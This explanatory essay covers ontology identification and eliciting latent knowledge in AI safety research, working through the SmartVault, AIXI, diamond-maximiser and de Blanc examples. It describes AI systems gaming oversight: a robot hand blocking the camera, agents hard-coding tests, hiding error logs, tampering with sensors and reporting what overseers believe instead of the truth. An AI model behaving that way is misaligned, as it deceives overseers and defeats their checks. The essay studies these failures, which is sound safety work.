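# Ontology identification in AI safety: what it aims to do, and whether safe AGI needs it

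## What it means to translate between an AI's concepts and ours

An advanced AI may represent the world in concepts that don't match the ones people use, because it learns its concepts in training and no programmer writes them down. Ontology identification is the AI safety research problem of finding which parts or functions of the AI's internal model stand for a given human concept, such as a person, a diamond or a theft. Without this correspondence, a goal or question in human terms may refer to the wrong thing inside the AI's model, or to nothing.

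*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the usual illustration, a building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI does. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast should rate highest. A plan that stops a burglar rates well, but so does one that lets the burglar leave with the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond in place.

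The predictor could hardly forecast that misleading video without working out what happens in the room, so the theft should leave some trace in its computation. To read that trace, the owners need to know what counts, in the predictor's own terms, as the diamond being in the room. They could also buy more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues consider sensible but not satisfying. They worry that a clever enough plan might fool the new cameras too, and they think owners are in an unstable position if they must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

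In a small real case described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. AI agents still find ways to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they often hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves.

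The robot hand is evidence that a score based on what people can see will sometimes reward a false appearance, but none of these examples is evidence that the systems had strange concepts. The white lines worked because the researchers could find out for themselves what the hand was doing. The SmartVault scenario assumes that the owners can't find out for themselves what is happening in the vault.

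### Ontologies and world models

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but AI safety researchers use the word for the set of things, properties and relations that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. A homeowner's ontology includes doors, burglars and diamonds, while a physics simulator's may include only particles and their positions.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, define ontology mathematically for a person who evaluates an AI. The person cares about a finite list of features. The person's ontology is a function λ that takes a complete course of events and returns a number for how strongly each feature is present. The person values the course of events by taking a weighted sum of these numbers. A separate function, ε, takes an observation and returns the feature strengths that the person believes are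 present.

One of their examples shows why they keep λ and ε apart. A reviewer evaluates computer code by four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One piece of code is valid but contains a security hole, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1). The reviewer misses the hole and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). The reviewer has the concept of a vulnerability but failed to detect this one. If the reviewer sees no vulnerabilities in the rest of the sample either, the ratings give no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, and a learning algorithm could fit all of them with a valuation that rewards security holes. Human concepts therefore differ from human judgements, and a translation into human terms should aim at the concepts.

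On the AI's side, we need to translate its world model, the part that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen. The term is loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter and requires an internal model of the environment's hidden state, of how that state produces observations, and of how actions change it. The stricter definition suits ontology identification better because the hidden state would include whether the diamond had been stolen. A program that only generated plausible continuations of videos might have no model of that state to translate.

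*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable AI must have a world model even if nobody built one into it. The theorem concerns agents that pursue whatever goal they are given in a fully observable environment. If such an agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works. The error of the reconstruction shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the hardest goals require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where the agent sees only part of the environment.

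Given these theorems, designers probably can't avoid the translation problem by leaving out an explicit world model. The theorems do less to solve the problem, because the reconstruction in the original theorem involves giving the agent goals in terms of the environment's states. It therefore starts with the vocabulary that ontology identification has to find.

An ontology mismatch occurs when human concepts have no simple counterpart in the AI's world model. Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds. An AI might model the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, so that "diamond" corresponds to a complicated function of many facts about atoms. Or it might make predictions about society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's internal structures are neither finer nor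 coarser than ours and people might not recognise them as abstractions at all. They considered this possible for the language models of 2021, in which they could recognise some computations but not many others. They also left open the possibility that the models mostly used human concepts that nobody had located yet.

### Goals, and how people give them to an AI

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. When a plan's outcome is uncertain, an agent can multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the plan's expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the plan with the largest sum.

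Nobody can write down a utility function for most of what people want, so developers often try to learn one. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As OpenAI described it in 2017, a person sees two clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. An algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains these choices, and the AI then learns by trial and error to earn as much of that reward as it can. In OpenAI's demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour.

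The theory behind the method has an assumption in it that matters here. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the standard model, in which a person prefers a sequence of events s to another sequence s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))).

G is the total reward of a sequence, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Since σ is invertible, unlimited comparisons reveal every difference in reward. They therefore determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But the comparisons reveal these differences only if the person sees everything that happens.

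Two more terms distinguish the ways training can go wrong. Outer alignment means that the training objective describes what people want. The robot hand was a failure of outer alignment, because the feedback rewarded what looked like a grasp. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the training objective. It fails if, for example, a system does well throughout training but turns out afterwards to be pursuing something else. Outer alignment directly requires translation, because someone has to state the objective in terms the AI can evaluate.

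### Who means what by "ontology identification"

The name has at least three uses, and a solution in one sense may not be a solution in another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is about tying a goal to a world model whose form the programmers do not know in advance. Suppose they want an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. They can define diamond as carbon atoms, each bound to four others, but they may be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even with perfect physics, they may not know how to find a carbon atom inside the agent's representation. The one thing they do understand is the input from the agent's webcam, but they cannot define the goal in terms of that input, because an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds can seize control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

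Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), use "ontology identification" more narrowly. They treat it as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. In this special case, the predictor and the human both work by inference in a probabilistic model, and the main difficulty is matching the two models. They picture both models as Bayes nets, networks whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Real predictors may be messier and may, for example, contain learned processes that pursue their own goals. ARC counted that as a separate difficulty, and could not say in 2021 whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of what remained of ELK.

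Erik Jenner, who co-wrote *When Your AIs Deceive You*, uses the term most broadly, for mapping an AI's beliefs about the world to representations that humans can correctly understand. This covers ARC's problem and much of interpretability research, which tries to understand a network from its internal workings. A researcher who asks whether an AI is considering a takeover, or whether a particular neuron really represents what it seems to, needs the same kind of mapping. From here on, "ontology identification" has this broad sense unless it is attributed to Yudkowsky or ARC, who use it more narrowly.

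### The translation map

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let U_human be a utility function that expresses what people want. It takes as input a state of the world as the human ontology describes it. The AI plans with states in its own ontology, and to those U_human simply does not apply. The missing piece is a translation map τ, a function that takes each state in the AI's ontology to a state in the human one. With τ in hand,

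U_AI = U_human∘τ,

which means that the AI evaluates a state by first translating it and then looking up what people think of the translation. (Jenner argues that any scheme for learning human values and having an AI optimise them needs such a map.)

The map runs from the AI's states to ours, and usually many AI states share one translation. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor records what is at every position (x, y, z), while the owner distinguishes only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. τ is easy to define here. It finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which region that position falls in. The construction is older than the ELK work. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used it for an agent that replaces its own world model and has to carry its goal over to the new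 one. In that version, the map may return a probability for each state instead of a single answer.

Suppose the vault's AI distinguishes just three states. In s1 the diamond is in the vault. In s2 the diamond is gone but the camera shows a diamond. In s3 the vault is visibly empty. The owners care only about whether the diamond is there, so U_human is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. We can compare a correct map with one that an algorithm learned from people's judgements of the video.

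| State in the AI's ontology | Correct τ | U_AI with correct τ | τ from video judgements | U_AI with that τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: diamond in vault | present | 1 | present | 1 |
| s2: diamond gone, camera shows a diamond | absent | 0 | present | 1 |
| s3: vault visibly empty | absent | 0 | absent | 0 |

The AI has two plans. Plan A is an honest attempt to guard the diamond, which leads to s1 with probability 0.9 and to s3 with probability 0.1. Plan B leads to s2 for certain. Under the correct map, plan A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and plan B has 0, so the AI picks A. Under the map from video judgements, plan A still has 0.9 but plan B has 1, so the AI picks B. The owners' values and the AI's forecasts are the same in both calculations, and only τ's treatment of s2 differs.

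Making the owners warier doesn't fix this. Suppose they suspect tampering, and whenever they see a diamond on the screen they believe with probability b that it is really there. A map based on their judgements translates s1 as "present with probability b", and it has to translate s2 the same way because the two states look identical on camera. The suspicion lowers both plans' scores in proportion, to 0.9b for plan A and b for plan B, so plan B still scores higher for every b above zero.

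Lang and colleagues prove a general form of this. They write J for how good a policy (a way of behaving) really is on average, and J_obs for how good its results look to a person who has only partial observations and some belief about what lies behind them. If the observations are a fixed function of the state and comparisons are unlimited, the policies that RLHF treats as best are the ones that maximise J_obs. For example, an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages will learn to hide the errors of a failed installation if users are optimistic enough about a clean log. However, J_obs equals J if the person knows exactly which policy the AI follows, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly about both. In the vault, such owners would know without watching the video that the AI had chosen plan B. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

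ARC calls a system that answers questions using one of these two kinds of map either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's model implies, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

### Necessary, sufficient and useful

The forum post *Red-teaming AI-safety concepts that rely on science metaphors* objects that ontology identification "seems neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe AI. Jenner, who advocates ontology identification, agrees, but thinks it is better to ask whether it is useful. Being necessary, being sufficient and being useful are different claims, and different evidence bears on each.

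If ontology identification is necessary, nobody will get a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) without solving it. One workable design for a safe AGI that does not need a correct τ would refute this claim. A weaker version applies only to certain routes, such as those that first learn human values and then optimise them, so a design that took another route would not refute it. Both versions also depend on how much counts as solving the problem, since a map that covers every human concept is much harder to build than one that settles whether a diamond is in a room.

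A correct translation is sufficient for safety only if every AGI that has one would be safe, so a single AGI that did serious harm despite having one would refute the claim that it is sufficient.

Usefulness is a claim about the research rather than the finished solution. Research on the problem is useful if it improves the prospects for safe AI more than the same work would elsewhere. It is not useful just because a solution is necessary. Every AGI will need electricity, but that does not give safety researchers a reason to work on power engineering. Research can also be useful when a solution would be neither necessary nor sufficient, just as seat belts are worth having although they are neither for surviving a car journey. A single counterexample cannot settle whether research is useful, because that depends on how likely the work is to succeed, how much partial success would help, and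 what else the same people could be doing.

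## Keeping a goal fixed when the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI that keeps learning may change its view of what kinds of things exist, and a goal stated in the old terms may then refer to nothing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes this from ordinary learning. If an agent learns of a dog called Fido, its goals about dogs now cover Fido too. If it instead decides that dogs don't exist, it loses the category those goals depended on. De Blanc called the second situation an ontological crisis.

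The diamond maximiser, an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible, is a thought experiment about keeping a goal intact through such changes. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses diamond because it has a crisp physical definition. If an AI failed to bring about happiness or justice, the fault might lie in how someone had defined them. The amount of diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, where carbon is any atom with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

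In a simplified version, the agent runs on a computer that nothing else in the universe can affect, and it meets no other agents like itself. It therefore doesn't have to reason about its own workings or about anyone who might predict its choices. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is plausibly ontology identification. The programmers may still not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of (the unknown substrate) or where to find them in the agent's model (the unknown representation).

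### Why AIXI can't look for diamonds

The usual test case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general-purpose agent. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation (such as webcam data) and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take its actions as input and predict the resulting observations and rewards.

AIXI begins with every possible program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). It discards programs that have made wrong predictions. For each possible plan, it takes the weighted average of the rewards that the remaining programs predict. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

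Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and 0 for pressing a button, and the longer program predicts the opposite. If only the next reward matters, the lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and the button 0.2. AIXI pulls the lever, and if no reward arrives, it discards the shorter program.

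*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the upper limit on a measure of intelligence that averages performance over all computable environments, and that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. Nobody can therefore build AIXI, but it is still useful here because any difficulty that remains for it can't be due to a shortage of computing power.

To make AIXI pursue diamonds, a programmer would have to replace the predicted reward with a predicted amount of diamond. The reward is easy to find because every program prints it in the same place, but no program has to print the amount of diamond. One program might keep a list of atoms and their positions, while another makes the same predictions from equations that never mention atoms. In an example from Arbital, a program predicts what the webcam will show by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and makes that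 prediction. The programmer would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, locate its concept of diamond, and hope that it had estimated how much diamond AIXI's world contained.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI so that it no longer needs rewards. Their version can pursue any continuous utility function of its history of actions and observations, where continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make little difference. This allows many more goals, but someone still has to specify the one we need. For example, the expected amount of diamond, given everything the agent has done and seen, could be such a function, but writing it down would still require knowing how to count diamonds inside the programs that explain the history.

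The functions that a programmer can write down directly are about the agent's inputs, which gives the agent a reason to tamper with those inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses Ring and Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward can get the maximum of 1 at every step by using the box, and averages less than 1 without it, so it will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists.

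### AIXI-atomic and the giant computer

If the problem is that AIXI's hypotheses can take any form, an obvious remedy is to require them all to use the same one. Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, built by programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms, written in a standard format. A carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

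In the thought experiment, the programmers' physics reproduces everything they have observed so far, with some ad hoc rules if necessary, and the agent can convert the simulated light that reaches its webcam into predicted webcam data. If the universe really were made of classical atoms, the agent might well fill it with diamonds.

In our universe, AIXI-atomic will eventually see the results of a quantum experiment. A human physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but the agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms, so it has to find one that would produce the same webcam data. Since a computer built of classical atoms can simulate quantum physics, the simplest hypothesis left is likely that an enormous computer of this kind is simulating a quantum world and sending the results to the webcam. The agent reaches this strange conclusion without any error of reasoning, because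 every simpler explanation lies outside the set it can consider.

AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise diamond in the universe that contains the computer. In its model, the carbon we would call real is only data in that computer's memory, so it doesn't count towards the amount of diamond. It isn't obvious what the agent would do.

Letting the agent believe in quantum physics doesn't help if its utility function stays the same. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to a quantum universe and 0.001 to the giant atomic computer. In the quantum universe, nothing registers as a type-6 object, so the utility function always returns 0. Action A would make a million tonnes of diamond in the quantum universe and none around the computer. Action B would make nothing in the quantum universe and one unit of diamond around the computer. The expected utility of A is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0, while that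 of B is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The agent therefore chooses B, just as it would if it had ruled out the quantum universe.

Programmers today know about quantum mechanics, so they wouldn't make this mistake. But quantum physics is only about a century old, and an AI doing new physics might find something more fundamental.

### Rebinding a goal to a new model

When the agent discovers nuclei, we want it to conclude that carbon atoms were always the atoms with six protons in their nucleus, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of producing this behaviour the utility rebinding problem. When the agent's model changes, its utility function must attach to whatever in the new model corresponds to what the agent valued in the old one.

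Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems of very different difficulty. The easiest are those in which a "bridge law" links a term in one theory to a term in another. For instance, the molecular theory of heat links the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules, so an agent that had to keep a room at 20 degrees could learn about molecules and keep pursuing the same goal. The problem is harder when many different physical arrangements can realise the same thing, as with pain in people and in other animals. It is harder still when the theories share too little for anyone to state a link between them. Even temperature can become difficult. De Blanc imagines an agent that defines temperature by the movement of atoms and then adopts a quantum ontology that may contain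 no atoms.

An AI is likely to need rebinding long before it does any new physics, because no realistic agent could model the world atom by atom. It would need what Arbital calls a multi-level map, which describes the same world at several levels of detail. The agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would know that wings consist of atoms without tracking each one. Such an agent can change how it represents diamonds just to save computation. If it replaces its list of the atoms in each crystal with one entry for the crystal's material and mass, its beliefs about the world stay the same, but a function that counts type-6 objects now returns zero. A learning system has reason to make changes like this whenever they let it calculate with less computation. Arbital's page, from around 2015, says that nobody had yet proposed a formalism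 for reasoning with multi-level maps, even one that assumed infinite computing power.

The page also suggests looking for a solution by restricting the agent's hypotheses to a format that people can read but that can still account for any evidence, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayes net whose variables can also depend on values from a moment earlier. AIXI-atomic's format could account for any evidence only by way of the giant computer. It makes sense to look for the cause of a picture in a dynamic Bayesian network, whereas an arbitrary program may have no part that corresponds to that cause. The hope is that the simplest network that explains the evidence will already contain a category for diamond. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind converge on much the same concepts. The approach fails if the simplest network simulates some other,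 unreadable program.

Even if the programmers can read the AI's model, they still have to find diamond in it. They could write a search for a structural description, such as things made of six each of three kinds of part, which bond to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral pattern. They could run the search again each time the model changed. Or they could show the AI labelled pictures and have it look for what caused them. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light, the camera and the geological pressure that formed the stone. Arbital also describes a stranger worry, which it credits to Christiano. If the AI is advanced enough to model distant superintelligences, those superintelligences could simulate many copies of it to make whatever they chose the most probable cause of its observations.

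If several things fit, the agent could ask its programmers. But it would need to know what a programmer is, and a change of ontology can disrupt that concept too. An agent that defines its programmers as certain arrangements of carbon atoms may be unable to identify them if its new ontology contains only quantum fields.

Hibbard had already worked through a small version of this programme, with a readable model and a search by description. The environment has three true/false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, and false otherwise; with probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it can use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees. It scores 1 whenever its action variable matches r.

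The designers can't mention r in the utility function, because the agent hasn't learned its model yet and they don't know what it will contain. Instead, they write "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent has to identify that variable. Apart from occasional random slips, the agent's observations usually repeat every seven steps. Two true/false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a seven-step cycle, so the agent has to infer a third. Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent is very likely to learn the right network, in which case the description fits exactly one variable and the utility function uses that one.

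Hibbard also proves that an agent with this model and goal won't use the delusion box. If it overwrote its observations, it would lose track of r after one of the random slips and would score less. This is an advantage over maximising rewards, but it depends on the description fitting the agent's model. If the model had two unobserved variables, the description would be ambiguous, and if it had none, the agent would have no goal. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that fit, and gives "John Smith is healthy" as an example of a goal. An AI would have to find both John Smith and health in its model, and Hibbard assumes algorithms exist to do this.

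Christiano, in comments on the Arbital page, doubted that this was a good way to frame the problem. He argued that writing goals by hand in the AI's own ontology would fail for other reasons, and that the diamond example makes the approach look more attractive than it is. In his view, a sensible design would learn from experience what the word "programmer" refers to. If the AI adopted a new physics, the same process could learn this again, but more likely the AI's beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made much the same response. Christiano did accept that there is some real problem in getting an agent to care about things in the outside world.

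I don't think anyone now expects to write an advanced AI's goals as a count of type-6 objects, so the objection seems right about AIXI-atomic.

It is less decisive about learned goals. A process that learns what "programmer" means from observations might take the word to mean the programmers themselves, or whatever produces the usual evidence of them. In the SmartVault example, the corresponding difference was between a diamond and a picture of one.

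### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc's formula for rebinding covers only very simple models, but it gives definite answers. The statement on Arbital's page that nobody had even a candidate formula does not account for it. Unlike AIXI-atomic, de Blanc's agent gives up its old ontology for a new one.

Both ontologies are finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from the current state to each possible next state. Another matrix, A, gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations, because those depend on the agent's body.

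In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The formula looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. It also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Good maps let each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the conditions are

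T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ for every action x,

A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹.

The last two conditions require that a state and its translation lead to similar observations. De Blanc measures each approximation's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the approximate probabilities q equal the true probabilities p. A program starts from random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total divergence. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result.

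The table shows that result. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the old third square.

| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would want. No map could be perfect, because four squares can't behave exactly like five. For example, moving right from the new third square should take the agent to the fourth, but a prediction made through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, where 0.715 is the probability that φ⁻¹ takes the old third square to the new fourth. The error does no harm here because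 the ends of the two corridors match so clearly.

The result is less satisfactory for the other goal, reaching the third square. In the old corridor, that square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions pick out the third and fourth squares respectively, and the formula sends the agent to the fourth whichever one the programmers had in mind. The original goal has the same ambiguity, since the right end was also three steps from the left end. De Blanc mentions that the agent might conceivably stop one step short of the new right end, but finds this less plausible. The utility function can't determine which square was meant, because it contains only a number for each old square, not the reason the square was good.

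Structure alone can also leave the map undetermined. For example, suppose an agent wants a lamp on but can't see it, and can either flip the switch or leave it. The model has two states that swap when the agent flips the switch and look the same to the agent. De Blanc requires that φ not depend on how the states are labeled. A map that matches "on" with "on" then fits perfectly, but so does one that matches "on" with "off", and an agent using the second map would keep the lamp off.

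De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point for the subject. It is too slow for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors or motors. It also needs both models to have explicit states and probabilities, which AIXI's programs don't provide. But it doesn't require anyone to understand what the new states mean, so within its narrow range it does address unknown representation.

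### When rebinding decides what matters

Discoveries can also reveal cases that the old concept didn't clearly cover. Before an agent knows about neutrons, it has no reason to divide carbon atoms into kinds. Afterwards it can see that most have six neutrons, while carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, and it slowly turns into nitrogen. It is up to whoever wanted the diamonds to decide whether one made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition settles the question by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write it that way only because he already knew that neutrons existed.

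Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something we should care about as we care about people. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily apply the word "person". Once we know that minds depend on brains with many parts, we can describe a creature that has only some of those parts. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than ours, and on Arbital's account it can plan and feel empathy but has no recursive language. We could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter.

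The disagreement shows up in the translation map φ. Suppose the old utility function assigns 1 to the survival of a person and 0 to that of anything else. A chimpanzee's survival is then worth 1 if φ translates the chimpanzee as a person, 0 if φ translates it as a non-person, and 0.5 if φ gives each a probability of one half. Each of these numbers is a moral judgement, but an algorithm that matches the structure of two models will produce one of them without any moral reason.

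People face the same kind of choice when their beliefs change. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor and goes to church every Sunday, and then loses her faith. She may decide to go on helping the poor because she now values the common good. Her old beliefs supported both habits, so she can't use them to decide which one to keep.

It is hard to say how often an AI would meet such cases. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises writers on the subject for usually choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want. Stuart Armstrong, interviewed for AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), describes a scale that runs from a car painted a new colour, which is plainly still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do. Borderline cases also matter more to a maximiser than to most people. If some odd material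 counts as diamond and takes fewer resources to make than ordinary diamond, a diamond maximiser will fill the universe with that material.

A purely technical method could still help a good deal with rebinding. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of rebinding from the part that depends on values. For example, the agent might attach its goal to carbon-12, recognise carbon-14 as a doubtful case, and ask about it. But the method can't answer every doubtful case correctly from the structure of the two models alone, because the answer depends partly on what people value. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where a translation learned from purely factual answers would get that information. The method's designers would have to supply the missing judgements in advance, or give the agent a reliable way to recognise doubtful cases and find someone to ask.

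## Why correct training answers do not fix the translation

An AI that asks people about doubtful cases is still unsafe if it gets clear cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to clear cases, where people already understand the question and it has a definite answer. For example, if a thief quickly swaps the diamond in the SmartVault for a fake and runs off with the real one, the diamond is gone. They don't expect an AI to decide whether the diamond is still there if a thief replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

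With their approach, the programmers also don't have to define diamond in the AI's own terms. They attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The predictor first computes what is happening in the vault, then turns the result into a forecast video. The reporter learns from examples to use that first result to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

A reporter can get every training question right without translating anything, and people can supply examples only where they know the answer. In the simplest training strategy, a weak AI operates the vault using plans that people can follow. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but clumsily enough that everyone notices. People label each case, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, adjusts the reporter in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the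 labels. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already models the scene and the reporter only has to put the result into words.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how, they suppose that both the predictor and the vault's owner think in Bayes nets. Each node in a Bayes net has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes whose arrows lead into it. Inference means using the known values of some nodes to calculate probabilities for all the others. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as known, infers the rest, and uses the result to predict the second part of the video. Its other nodes could represent anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire.

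Suppose the owner's net assigns a 10 per cent chance to a thief getting the diamond out and, independently, a 1 per cent chance to someone having tampered with the camera. A working camera shows what is there, and a tampered one always shows a diamond. If she sees a diamond on the screen, either it is there, which had a prior probability of 0.9, or it is gone and the picture is false, which had a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that the diamond is there is therefore 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9 per cent, by her net. The predictor forecasts the same picture, but its net covers the effects of actions that she can't follow, and it assigns a probability of 98 per cent to the diamond being gone.

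A direct translator would report a 2 per cent chance that the diamond is there, and a human simulator would report 99.9 per cent. The table compares how they get their answers.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from the predictor | The inferred values of whichever nodes bear on the question | Only the two parts of the video and the actions |
| Computes | The corresponding values in the owner's net | What the owner would infer from that video and those actions |
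| Answer when the diamond is safe and in view | Present | Present |
| Answer after a theft that people can see | Absent | Absent |
| Answer after a theft hidden by tampering | Absent | Present |

The training examples include only cases where the two reporters agree. If people label all of them correctly, both reporters have zero loss, and the labels do not steer gradient descent towards either. The reporters disagree only about hidden thefts, which the owner built the reporter to reveal. If training has produced the human simulator, the search for good plans will again favour plans that deceive her.

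Christiano and colleagues also give a fully explicit version. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor knows the rules and assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid. People see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and they explain the changing counts with objects such as "type D", which has a size of five and moves diagonally.

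To answer whether there is a D at some place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the five-cell pattern people have been calling D there. The human simulator takes the cell counts from each history and reports what a person would infer from them, so it can't distinguish two patterns that produce the same counts. In this example, the right translation exists and is precise, because it is a list of cell patterns.

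The tie can arise even when the AI and its overseers have the same concepts. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assume that both sides describe the world with the same variables and still find the problem. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "correct" and "this engineer would call it correct" fit the labels equally well, but they give different answers for code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

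### What wrong labels do

The direct translator can at best tie with the human simulator in training, because the labels are people's answers. Suppose the weak AI's tampering fools the owner once, and she labels the diamond as present. The direct translator answers "absent", which training counts as an error, while the human simulator copies her mistake and keeps a perfect score. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point about a chatbot being trained to be truthful. If the trainers mark one false answer as right, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, but "say what the trainer believes" still does.

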